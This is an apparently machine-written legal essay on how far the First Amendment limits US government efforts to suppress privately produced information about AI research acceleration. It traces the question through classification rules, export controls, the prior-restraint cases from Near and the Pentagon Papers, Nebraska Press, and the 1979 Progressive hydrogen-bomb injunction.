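# First Amendment limits on US government control of privately generated information about AI

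## What information is at stake and what the government may already keep secret

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press," and courts hold the President and federal agencies to the same rule. Most arguments about speech and national secrecy concern the government's own secrets, such as a leaked cable or a former spy's memoir. A smaller and less settled body of law concerns privately generated information, meaning what people or companies find out without government funds, contracts or access to government secrets. Since 1946, when Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act, federal officials have claimed some control over this information too, and have fought over it with a magazine, cryptographers and, most recently, AI developers. No court has yet ruled on a new kind of privately generated information,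 which is what AI companies, their employees and outside researchers publish about research acceleration, the use of AI systems to speed up AI research and development.

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Its post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also covers how well Anthropic oversees its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) and how it divides its computing power.

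To get the number, Anthropic rated the work in its internal records, including Slack messages, on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL0, AI has no part in the task. At AL3, AI "collaborates," doing large portions of the work under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads," AI does most of the job after a person gives a broad instruction and keeps watch. At AL5, AI would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution with no human involved. Anthropic put more than 90% of its measured work in August at AL3 or above, including 26% at AL4 and none at AL5. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote for Bloomberg that Claude "also" collaborates on about 90% of staff work, which reads as though the two shares were separate.

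Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of its AI R&D work that Claude leads is uncertain. The company acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). It published the figure anyway to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows," as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

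Anthropic's managers could have decided not to publish the post. If a federal official had learned of it a day early, the government's legal power to stop it would have depended on the kind of information it contained, the law the official invoked, and how far the First Amendment limits that law.

### Five kinds of publication

What people publish about research acceleration falls into five kinds, and they differ in how much a reader could do with them.

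Acceleration figures are published measurements of how much AI systems speed up AI development, such as the 26%. Anthropic has also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. A rival can learn from such numbers how fast Anthropic is moving, but almost nothing about how to match it. The numbers are also hard to replace. Anthropic argued in its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot reveal this speed-up and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies.

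Research methods are how a laboratory sets agents to work on experiments, checks their output and feeds the results into the next model. Some disclosures fall between a figure and a method. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reported Anthropic's admission that human code review had become the constraint because Claude was generating so much code. That describes the pace of work, but a competitor can also learn from it where the next delay will come. The companies already withhold most of what they know about their methods. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

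Code and model weights differ from the other kinds of information because a computer can run them. Model weights are the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, make up a working AI model. Anyone who downloads them and has the necessary hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and these "open-weight" models are not far behind closed ones. According to Stanford HAI, the best closed-weight model led the best open-weight model by 3.3% as of March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024.

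Employees' warnings are mostly opinion, informed by some inside knowledge. Ghaffary reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a resignation post. A post like that may contain no technical detail. It carries weight because of where the writer worked, and people who held such jobs are usually bound by confidentiality agreements.

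Outsiders' measurements can rest on privileged access or only on public numbers. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave researchers from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data and let them interview staff. They concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to a news report, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible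 interpretations.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's published eightfold rise in merged code to estimate the increase in a researcher's total output, given that coding is only part of the job (Kwa 2026). He assumed that each line of code was as good and as wordy as before 2025, applied standard economic models, and found that under all of them coding agents alone more than doubled output. Colleagues at METR disagree with him, and he says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The estimate may well be wrong, but it matters legally because all its inputs were public. To suppress it, an official would have had to suppress Anthropic's figure beforehand or forbid people to reason from it.

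Other outsiders propose what to measure. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) set out metrics such as the share of AI research spending that goes to capital, because capability benchmarks may not reflect how much automation is happening. Work like this contains no company secrets but depends on companies for data. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology complained in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence about automated AI research is "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies."

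### Why ordinary classification does not cover private work

*Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed on December 29, 2009, sets the rules for classifying government information, including documents marked "Top Secret." An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The information must be "owned by, produced by or for," or "under the control of" the US government. It must fall into one of the order's subject categories. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

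No official can classify Anthropic's 26% figure, however damaging its publication might be, because the figure belongs to Anthropic, whose staff produced it from company records on company time. Its subject matter alone would not prevent classification, since one of the categories of information that may be classified is scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and a determined official could argue that the pace of American AI research belongs there.

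Work done under a government contract can be classified because it is "produced for" an agency. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Such a company can hold classified results from a government project and unclassified results from its own research, both about the same model.

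Voluntary cooperation is a less obvious case. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, which McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) summarizes, calls on developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, and directs national security agencies to create a framework for evaluating AI risks. If an agency tests such a model and writes up the results, the government can classify the write-up because it produced it. But the government would have a weak argument for claiming control of the company's own measurements just because it holds a copy. The 2009 order defines "control" as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and here the company originated it.

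Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, still governed classification in the summer of 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, issued new procedures for declassification appeals on August 17. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), its director, Michael Thomas, described the order as the source of the classification rules and his reforms as consistent with it. A Pentagon memo of October 5 started a pilot of AI tools for classifying and declassifying documents, which concerns how officials apply the rules. No published order from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed the ownership condition.

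A president could rewrite the order alone, but an executive order cannot by itself give the President a power over private citizens that neither Congress nor the Constitution has granted. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in 1952, when it held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority. To control information that a private person holds, the government therefore needs a statute or that person's consent.

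### The other routes

The government already has several ways to restrict the disclosure of information. Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain nuclear information is Restricted Data, which is secret from its creation, whoever produces it. The Commissioner for Patents can order an inventor to keep the contents of a patent application secret, but this power doesn't cover information that nobody tries to patent. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department can require a license before anyone sends controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreign person inside the United States. Criminal statutes, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917, let prosecutors charge people who disclose information relating to the national defense. People and companies that want access to government secrets or government business agree by contract to limit what they reveal. National Law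 Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026) describes an order of November 20, 2026, that directs contractors to withhold from Congress communications that officials deem privileged. An agency that funds research can also attach conditions on publication.

Contracts and funding conditions bind only those who agree to them, so they don't cover a company that does its own research with its own money. The Restricted Data category covers only nuclear information. Export licensing is the broadest of the remaining controls, because it applies to private parties who never dealt with the government and because officials can add new technologies to the list of controlled items.

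### The First Amendment in outline

Each of these powers is subject to the First Amendment, which restricts only the government, a limit lawyers call the state-action rule. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court applied the rule to a private nonprofit that ran New York's public-access television channels and had suspended two producers over a film critical of it. The producers lost because the nonprofit was not the government. Anthropic is also a private party, so the First Amendment does not restrict its redactions to METR's report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." A reader who disagrees can criticize him but has no constitutional claim against him.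 If an official ordered the same redactions for the same reason, Anthropic and METR would both have a claim, and the official would have to prove that the reason was valid.

Officials also cannot avoid the rule by pressuring a private company to censor for them. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court let the gun-rights group sue a New York regulator for allegedly pressuring insurers to cut ties with it. Officials may persuade, but they may not threaten legal or regulatory punishment to suppress speech. When an agency with power over a company's exports makes a "voluntary" request, it can be hard to tell whether the request is persuasion or a threat.

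Companies have free-speech rights. The Supreme Court held in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) that speech on public questions is protected even when the speaker is a corporation. Anthropic can therefore invoke the First Amendment for its figure much as Coxon can for his resignation post.

Courts distrust both prior restraint and subsequent punishment of speech, but they distrust prior restraint far more. A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that blocks speech before anyone hears it. An order on September 16 forbidding Anthropic to publish would have been a prior restraint. A prosecution on September 18 would have been subsequent punishment, and the public would already have had the figure while Anthropic argued its case. Under an injunction, the public has to wait for the information, and a speaker who disobeys generally risks punishment for contempt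 even if a higher court later finds the order unlawful.

Courts also ask why a rule applies. A rule that applies because of the speech's topic or message is content-based, and courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to serve it. Few rules survive this test. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona town's sign code that allowed political signs to be larger, and to stay up longer, than signs directing people to a church service, even though nobody had shown any hostility to the church.

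Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to rules that have some purpose other than controlling content. Such a rule must serve an important government interest and must not burden speech substantially more than that interest requires. David O'Brien, who burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War, lost under a test of this kind in 1968. The Supreme Court accepted that the government wanted draft cards kept intact to run the draft, regardless of what people meant by burning them.

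A ban on publishing the share of a laboratory's research that its models lead would be clearly content-based, because an official would have to read a post to know whether the ban applied. So would a ban on warnings like Coxon's. Model weights are harder to classify, because the government could argue that it is regulating what the weights do on a computer, not what they express.

Finally, a few categories of speech get little or no protection, among them incitement to imminent lawless action, true threats, defamation and fraud. Of these, only fraud clearly bears on acceleration figures. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and if it had invented the 26% to impress investors, securities law could have punished it. The fraud exception does not cover a figure that the company believes and labels as a prototype. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the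 Supreme Court refused to recognize new unprotected categories merely because a court judges that the speech does more harm than good, which would make it difficult to add "dangerous facts about AI" to the list.

A closer fit is speech that presents a grave and imminent threat the government has the power to prevent. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who lied about having won the Medal of Honor, four justices listed this last among the traditional categories of speech the government may restrict. They added that a restriction on this ground is the most difficult to sustain, and cited the Pentagon Papers case.

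## The rule against prior restraint and the Pentagon Papers case, 1931–1976

The Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case under the rule against prior restraint, which it had established forty years earlier in a dispute over a Minneapolis scandal sheet. Any official who tried to stop a publication about AI today would have to overcome the same rule.

### Near v. Minnesota

A 1925 Minnesota law let courts shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. In the autumn of 1927, Jay Near and Howard Guilford published nine issues of the *Saturday Press*. The paper accused the police chief of taking graft from gangsters, and the county attorney, Floyd Olson, of knowing about the rackets and doing too little. Much of its content was antisemitic abuse. Gunmen shot Guilford after the first issue. Olson sued to close the paper, and a judge permanently barred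 the two men from publishing it, or any other newspaper of the same kind, under any name. Violating the order was contempt of court, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 or up to a year in jail.

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court held, 5–4, that this use of the law violated the freedom of the press. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for the majority, judged the law by its effect rather than by the label "nuisance." It let officials bring a publisher before a judge and silence him unless he proved that his charges were true and that he had published them "with good motives and for justifiable ends." Hughes called that the essence of censorship. He wrote that the chief purpose of a free press guarantee was to prevent restraint before publication, and that officials whom a newspaper had slandered could sue for libel afterward. The ruling did not depend on whether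 Near's charges were true or might provoke violence.

Justice Pierce Butler objected in dissent that no Minnesota censor reviewed articles before publication. He argued that a judge had acted after a trial, against a business that had already published nine defamatory issues. Hughes thought this difference was too small to matter. He reasoned that if a legislature could make a publisher justify himself to a judge, it could also make him do so to an administrative officer, which would be one step from full censorship. Hughes's view prevailed, so the rule covers court injunctions as well as licensing offices.

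Hughes allowed exceptions to the rule. He wrote that in wartime nobody would question that a government could prevent actual obstruction of recruiting, or publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops." He also listed obscenity and incitement to violence or to the forcible overthrow of the government. These exceptions did not decide Near's case, so they were dicta, remarks that do not bind later courts, but later judges have treated the troopship example as the model of what the government may stop. The model is narrow, because an enemy submarine commander could use a sailing date without further research, and deaths would follow within days. But the information need not be leaked. A dockworker could learn the date by watching the troops board, without ever seeing a government document, and Hughes made no exception for him.

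### Freedman v. Maryland and the licensing of speech

Films had weaker protection than newspapers. As late as 1961 the Court let Chicago require distributors to submit every film to city officials before showing it. By 1962 only Kansas, New York, Maryland, Virginia and a few cities still censored films, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*. That year a Baltimore theater owner, Ronald Freedman, set out to test Maryland's law by showing *Revenge at Daybreak*, a French film about the Irish revolution, without submitting it. Maryland convicted him for this, although nobody found anything objectionable in the film.

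The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in 1965. Justice William Brennan's opinion let states continue to screen films in advance, but only under a procedure designed to prevent a ban from standing merely because no one had challenged it in court. The summary at the start of the opinion lists the requirements, now known as the Freedman safeguards.

The censor bears the burden of proving that the Constitution does not protect a film, so if the evidence is evenly balanced, the exhibitor may show it.

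The law must require the censor to grant the license or go to court within a short, specified period. The censor cannot refuse a license and then wait for the exhibitor to sue, as Maryland's could. Any restraint before a judge rules may only preserve the status quo, and only for the shortest time compatible with sound judicial procedure.

The court must also decide promptly. Even a distributor who expects to win may cut or drop the film if a ruling would take a year, and the censor then prevails without proving anything.

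Chicago's ordinance gave the city 50 to 57 days to finish its own process before going to court. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was too long to count as "brief." It also faulted Illinois for not guaranteeing a prompt decision by the trial judge. By the Court's measure, an agency that took two months to answer a request to publish a research paper would fail on timing alone.

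Lawyers have applied the safeguards well beyond films, including in the encryption cases of the 1990s. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025), a legal study of how the government might license AI models and classify AI research, lists four requirements for a licensing scheme. It adds to the safeguards a requirement of clear standards for approval or denial, which comes from a separate line of cases about officials with too much discretion. It also points out that a content-neutral permit system, such as one that allocates picnic sites in a park, does not need the safeguards. An office that cleared statements about AI research could not use that exemption.

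### Seventeen days in June 1971

The Pentagon Papers case concerned a classified Defense Department study, "History of U.S. Decision-Making Process on Viet Nam Policy." The study filled 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages and covered events up to 1968. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Classified Documents*, Daniel Ellsberg, a former government official, gave it to the newspapers. *New York Times* reporters worked on it in secret for about three months.

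The *Times* began its series on Sunday, June 13, 1971. The government sent a telegram of protest on Monday and went to federal court in Manhattan on Tuesday, June 15. Judge Murray Gurfein ordered the newspaper to stop publishing while he considered the case. As far as Brennan could determine, the United States had never before tried to enjoin a newspaper from publishing information in its possession. Gurfein held a hearing on June 18 and ruled for the *Times* the next day. He did not believe that publishing "these historical documents" would seriously breach national security, according to the reference article *New York Times Co. v. United States*. The appeals court still kept his temporary order in force.

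By then the *Washington Post* had obtained much of the study and begun its own series, and the government sued the *Post* too. Judge Gerhard Gesell heard the case on June 21 and ruled against the government the same day. Both appeals courts heard arguments on June 22 and decided on June 23. The Washington court sided with the *Post*, while the New York court sent the *Times* case back to Gurfein to decide whether particular items would "pose such grave and immediate danger" to national security that he should block their publication.

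On June 24, the *Times* asked the Supreme Court to step in. The Court agreed on June 25, kept the restraints in place until it ruled, and heard argument on Saturday, June 26, less than two hours after the justices received the briefs. On June 30, the newspapers won six to three in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), after the *Times* had been under court order for 15 days.

The Court's opinion is unsigned and three paragraphs long. It quotes two earlier decisions to say that any prior restraint bears a "heavy presumption" against its validity and that the government carries a heavy burden in justifying one. The Court agreed with two district courts and one appeals court that the government had not met that burden. The opinion does not describe what would have met it, so lawyers have to look for that in the nine separate opinions, one by each justice.

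### The nine opinions

Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would not have allowed an injunction at all. Black thought the Court should have ruled against the government without hearing argument, and he called "security" a "broad, vague generality" that could not override the First Amendment. Douglas relied on the text of the amendment, but he also reviewed the statutes and found none that barred newspapers from publishing this material. He noted that Congress in 1917 had rejected a proposal to let the President prohibit publications useful to an enemy.

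Brennan accepted a very small class of exceptions. He would have required proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause an event "kindred to imperiling the safety of a transport already at sea," a reference to Hughes's troopship example. He was willing to assume that the government might also suppress, even in peacetime, information whose release would set off a nuclear holocaust. But the government had argued only that publishing the Vietnam study "could" or "might" do harm, which Brennan considered insufficient. He applied the same standard to temporary orders, so in his view even the first one, which Gurfein issued to give himself time to read, violated the First Amendment.

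Brennan wrote in a footnote that his own *Freedman* opinion was "not in point." The film cases allowed short restraints because obscenity has no constitutional protection and someone had to determine which films were obscene. But nobody doubted that the Vietnam study was protected speech. On this reasoning, a licensing office that decides quickly still needs a lawful ground for refusing a license.

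Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, wrote that the executive has enormous power over defense and diplomacy and so has the duty to keep its own secrets through its own rules. The government was now asking judges to do that job, with no statute to apply. Stewart believed the executive was right that some of the documents should stay secret. But he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure of any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people," the standard known as the Stewart test.

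White, in an opinion Stewart joined, was more reluctant. He was confident that publication would substantially damage public interests, but he voted against the injunction, "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization." He then discussed at length the criminal statutes that prosecutors might use once the newspapers had published.

Justice Thurgood Marshall barely discussed the First Amendment. He argued that by issuing the injunction, the courts would be making law that Congress had declined to pass. Congress had refused to give the President the power to prohibit such publication in 1917, and in 1957 it had turned down a bill to make it a crime to disclose secret documents willfully.

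The dissenters objected first that the cases had moved too fast. "We do not know the facts of the cases," wrote Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wanted a full trial. He also found it hard to believe that a great newspaper would not report stolen government documents to the authorities. Justice John Harlan, joined by Burger and Justice Harry Blackmun, would have let judges decide only whether the subject fell within the President's foreign-relations power and whether the Secretary of State or of Defense had personally concluded that disclosure would irreparably harm national security. If both were true, judges could not second-guess the prediction of harm. Blackmun wanted courts to weigh the press's broad right to print against the government's "very narrow right" to prevent publication, under standards that he said did not yet exist.

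### How Stewart's sentence became the test

Lawyers now treat Stewart's standard as the rule of the case, although only he and White signed it. If the government sought an injunction without a statute authorizing it, and could prove that harm was likely but not certain, five justices would vote no. Black and Douglas would always do so, Brennan required at least as much certainty as Stewart, and Stewart and White would find the proof insufficient. Those five votes would defeat the government however Marshall voted. To win, the government must therefore meet at least Stewart and White's standard.

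In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Court held that when no single explanation has five votes, the holding is the position of the justices who agreed with the result on the narrowest grounds. Applying that rule to the First Amendment opinions in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case makes Justice Stewart's position the holding. In 1979, a federal judge used Stewart's wording when he stopped a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

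Some writers on AI law attribute Stewart's sentence to the whole Court. Mark and Scher quote it as what the government "must demonstrate" and cite page 714 of the official reports, which is the unsigned opinion. Stewart's sentence is on page 730. The error matters because not all six justices in the majority agreed with him. A reader who thinks they did will believe the rule is more settled than it is, and will miss what White and Stewart said about Congress, which a future administration would rely on.

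The wording of Stewart's test is demanding. The government had proposed a standard of "grave and irreparable danger," which White addressed directly. Stewart replaced "danger" with "damage" and added "surely." Both justices thought publication would cause some harm, but still voted to allow it. Mark and Scher conclude that a restraint on AI research could survive the test only with hard evidence of harm, which is a correct reading of Stewart.

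### What the case left open

When the government went to court in 1971, no act of Congress authorized it to seek an injunction, as Black, Stewart, White and Marshall all noted. Stewart wrote that if Congress passed a law authorizing civil suits against publication, courts would have to decide whether that law was constitutional, and he did not say how he would decide. Under such a law, Black, Douglas and Brennan would still side with the newspapers, and the three dissenters would have a stronger case. The outcome would depend on Stewart, White and Marshall, none of whom had committed himself. Marshall's whole argument was that Congress had refused to give the executive this power. The newspapers won six to three, but with such a law they could be sure of only three votes. The Atomic Energy Act did authorize injunctions, which is why the hydrogen-bomb case eight years later was harder for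 the press.

The decision also left open prosecution after publication, and White almost encouraged it. He listed the statutes that protect photographs of military installations, communications intelligence and documents relating to the national defense, and said he would have "no difficulty" upholding convictions on facts that would not justify an injunction. Stewart joined that opinion, and two of the dissenters, Burger and Blackmun, broadly endorsed its discussion of criminal penalties. These four justices thought that a newspaper could defeat an injunction and still be validly prosecuted for publishing. Douglas and Black thought the main espionage provision did not cover publishing. It punishes anyone who "communicates" defense information, and Douglas pointed out that Congress had written "publishes" into neighboring sections when it meant to include publishing. The government did not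 charge either newspaper.

Douglas read the material that the government considered most sensitive and reported, "It is all history, not future events." Publishing history does damage through people's reactions, as when an ally takes offense or a negotiator loses trust. Publishing a working design lets readers build the thing, and they can still do so after the government has repaired its relationships. Apart from Brennan's aside about a nuclear holocaust, the justices had no occasion to consider technical information of that sort. Most publications about research acceleration are closer to history. The 26% figure that Anthropic published, for example, measures work already done. A detailed account of how to organize AI agents to improve the next model would be more like a design, though a reader would still need the computing power to use it.

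### Whose secrets they were

Government officials wrote and classified the Vietnam study, which was then leaked. In 1971 the government had every claim an owner can have, including that its property had been stolen, and still lost. Burger and Harlan both pressed the theft point in their dissents. People who argue for private researchers usually say the government's ownership of the study makes their own case stronger. A company that publishes its own measurements has taken nothing from anyone, so on this view the government should find it harder to block publication.

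The private origin of information can also be read as making its publication a different case from the Pentagon Papers, but not a stronger one. Justice Stewart's answer to the government was that it should guard its own files better. The government could follow that advice for a Pentagon study, but not for a discovery in a private laboratory, where it has no files to guard and no employees to discipline. Its lawyers could argue that a legal order is the only tool they have. Justices Black and Douglas praised the newspapers for exposing the conduct of officials, which a company's report on its own engineering does not do.

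In a footnote, White listed prior restraints that Congress had authorized against private parties. The National Labor Relations Board can order an employer to stop threatening workers, and the Federal Trade Commission can order a company to stop unfair methods of competition. Such orders often limit what a company may say. White distinguished them from a request, without statutory authority, to stop the press from "publishing information about the affairs of government." Because an AI company is a private party and its research is not information about the affairs of government, an administration acting under a statute could argue that its order was like those White accepted.

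The argument's weak point is that both agencies act against businesses that have broken some other law, by coercing workers or competing unfairly, and limit speech as part of the remedy. A company that publishes a true figure about its own research has broken no law unless Congress makes publishing it illegal. The stronger-case view seems the better one for reports about how AI companies are run, which voters need for much the same reason they needed the Vietnam study. It is less convincing for technical instructions.

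### Nebraska Press and the weighing of unlikely harms

In October 1975 police in Sutherland, Nebraska, a town of about 850 people, arrested Erwin Simants for murdering six members of a neighboring family. Simants had confessed. Judge Hugh Stuart feared that news coverage would prejudice any local jury, so he barred reporters from publishing the confession and other facts strongly implicating Simants until jurors had been chosen. The news organizations appealed, and in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976) all nine justices held the order unconstitutional.

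Burger, who had dissented in 1971, wrote the Court's opinion, and four other justices joined it. He called prior restraints the most serious and least tolerable infringement of First Amendment rights, but he used a formula from Judge Learned Hand rather than Stewart's test. Hand had written in 1950, in a case about Communist Party leaders, that a court must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies the restriction on speech needed to avoid the danger. Burger applied the formula by considering how much publicity there would be, whether other measures would protect the trial, and whether the order would work. Stuart could have moved or delayed the trial, or questioned jurors more closely, and his order could not stop 850 neighbors from talking. His prediction about jurors was also speculative, because it rested on "factors unknown and unknowable."

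The formula supports a restraint when *p* × *G* is greater than *B*, where *p* is the probability that publication causes the harm, *G* is the size of that harm and *B* is the damage done by silencing the speaker. Burger put no numbers into it, and no court would, but invented numbers show how far its results can differ from those of Stewart's test. Two useful cases to compare are a sailing date that an enemy will almost certainly use to sink a ship with 300 people aboard, and a technical paper that adds one chance in a thousand of a disaster killing a million.

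| Publication | Chance of harm | Deaths if it happens | Discounted harm | Stewart test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing date | 95% | 300 | 285 deaths | Probably met |
| Technical paper | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 deaths | Not met |
| Same paper, lower estimate | 0.001% | 1,000,000 | 10 deaths | Not met |

Under Stewart's test, the technical paper could be published, because a 1-in-1,000 chance of damage is not sure damage. Under Hand's formula, the paper's expected harm is about three and a half times that of the troopship's sailing date, so a judge who would block publication of the sailing date has a stronger reason to block the paper. A large enough *G* makes up for almost any *p*, which is why the formula would appeal to a government worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

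The last row shows the problem with this calculation. If the chance is one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the discounted harm falls from 1,000 deaths to 10, and nobody has good enough evidence about an unprecedented disaster to know which estimate is right. The judge would in effect be choosing between experts. Burger's treatment of the Nebraska order suggests that a restraint should fail when the probability of harm is a guess. He also asked whether the order would work, and an order that only partly works prevents fewer deaths. If another laboratory had an even chance of publishing the same method within weeks, and the order could not stop it, the order would remove perhaps half of the risk, or 500 deaths if the chance is one in 1,000.

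Stewart did not accept the weighing. He and Marshall joined an opinion by Brennan that would have barred judges from ever using such orders to protect a fair trial. A majority of the Court adopted the formula, but in a dispute over jurors. The Stewart test comes from a dispute over national security, but only two justices signed it. The Supreme Court has never said which one governs when the government asks a judge to stop a publication because of a harm that is enormous but unlikely.

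## Atomic secrets and the Progressive injunction, 1946–1979

In March 1979 the government asked a federal judge in Milwaukee to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government feared the article would make nuclear war more likely, though nobody could say by how much. Unlike in 1971, its lawyers could point to an act of Congress that let them ask for an injunction.

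### Secret from creation

The Army built the first atomic bombs under rigid secrecy in the wartime Manhattan Project. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, Congress kept those controls when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which handed atomic energy to a civilian commission. The act protected what it called Restricted Data, which included all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Congress added weapon design when it rewrote the act in 1954. The current definition, which appears in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, covers the same subjects but refers to "special nuclear material" (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) instead of fissionable material.

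Unlike ordinary classification, Restricted Data has no ownership condition. Information falls within the definition because of its subject alone, and no official has to designate it. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a warhead design on her own, with no government contact, holds Restricted Data from the moment she does so. Such information is therefore nicknamed "born secret." The definition does not mention private research, so this reading rests on the word "all."

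Data leave the category only when the government removes them. The definition has no exemption for facts that a newspaper or encyclopedia has already printed. Under the U.S. Code, officials must decide from time to time which data people can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security." They may now also return some information to the category after removing it.

The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* sets penalties for anyone who has such data, "lawfully or unlawfully," and "communicates, transmits, or discloses" it. A person who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to life in prison. A person who only has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to do either faces up to ten years and a fine of up to $50,000 ($10,000 in 1979). Acquiring Restricted Data is a crime only for someone with the harmful intent, so ordinary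 readers of a magazine that published it would not be liable, though its editor could be.

The injunction power comes from a different part of the U.S. Code, headed "Injunction proceedings." When the commission (by 1979, the Department of Energy) judges that someone has violated the act or is about to, the Attorney General may ask a court for an order to stop it. This is a general enforcement clause for atomic energy law, and it does not mention publishing.

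### How a freelance writer found the design

Howard Morland was a freelance writer who wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons. In 1978 he was lecturing to activists who opposed nuclear power, and he thought a model warhead that opened like a book would get their attention. To build it, he needed to know what was inside a real one. He later told a law school symposium that he began by asking a physics seminar at the University of Alabama whether anyone knew the H-bomb secret (Morland 2005). A student from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, gave him an answer that proved partly right.

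Morland read two encyclopedia articles on the hydrogen bomb and compared their drawings. One of the articles was by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the weapon. Morland also interviewed five eminent people, none of whom, he said, "was both helpful and knew the secret." In the spring of 1978 *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, gave him $500 for travel, and he took the unclassified guided tours of six of the seven factories that made the bomb's components. That November, at Los Alamos, he showed one of the encyclopedia drawings to a Manhattan Project veteran and asked him to add detail. The veteran mentioned something missing from the drawing, and Morland worked out most of the rest from there.

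Morland held no security clearance and stole nothing, but he used more than printed sources. A 1981 review of his book in The Christian Science Monitor credited him with "cagey interviewing of unsuspecting scientists" as well as research in public sources. Even with his account, it is hard to tell how much of the article came from people who had once worked inside the secret program and how much from his own reasoning.

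The government learned of the article from people who did not want to suppress it. In January 1979 Morland sent his manuscript and drawings to Sam Day, the managing editor. Day sent a copy of the drawings to George Rathjens, an MIT professor who for years had challenged his graduate students to figure out the secret. Rathjens sent them to Washington for a classification review. Morland was alarmed, but Day and the editor, Erwin Knoll, promised to fight any censorship up to the Supreme Court and to defy the Court if they lost. Morland agreed to be a defendant partly to test the Atomic Energy Act in court.

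### Twenty-seven days

On February 27 the Department of Energy received the full article, with a letter from Day asking it to verify the article's technical accuracy. The trial judge's findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren 1979) describe what followed. On March 1 the department's general counsel telephoned the editors, told them that the article contained Restricted Data and asked them not to publish it. Officials flew out the next day and offered to help rewrite the secret parts. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, Knoll replied that he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background could so readily penetrate such an important secret. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer announced that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order.

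The government sued on March 8. The judge in Madison disqualified himself, and the case went to Robert Warren in Milwaukee, who issued a temporary restraining order on March 9. He had planned a full hearing for March 16 but moved it to March 26 because both sides wanted more time for affidavits.

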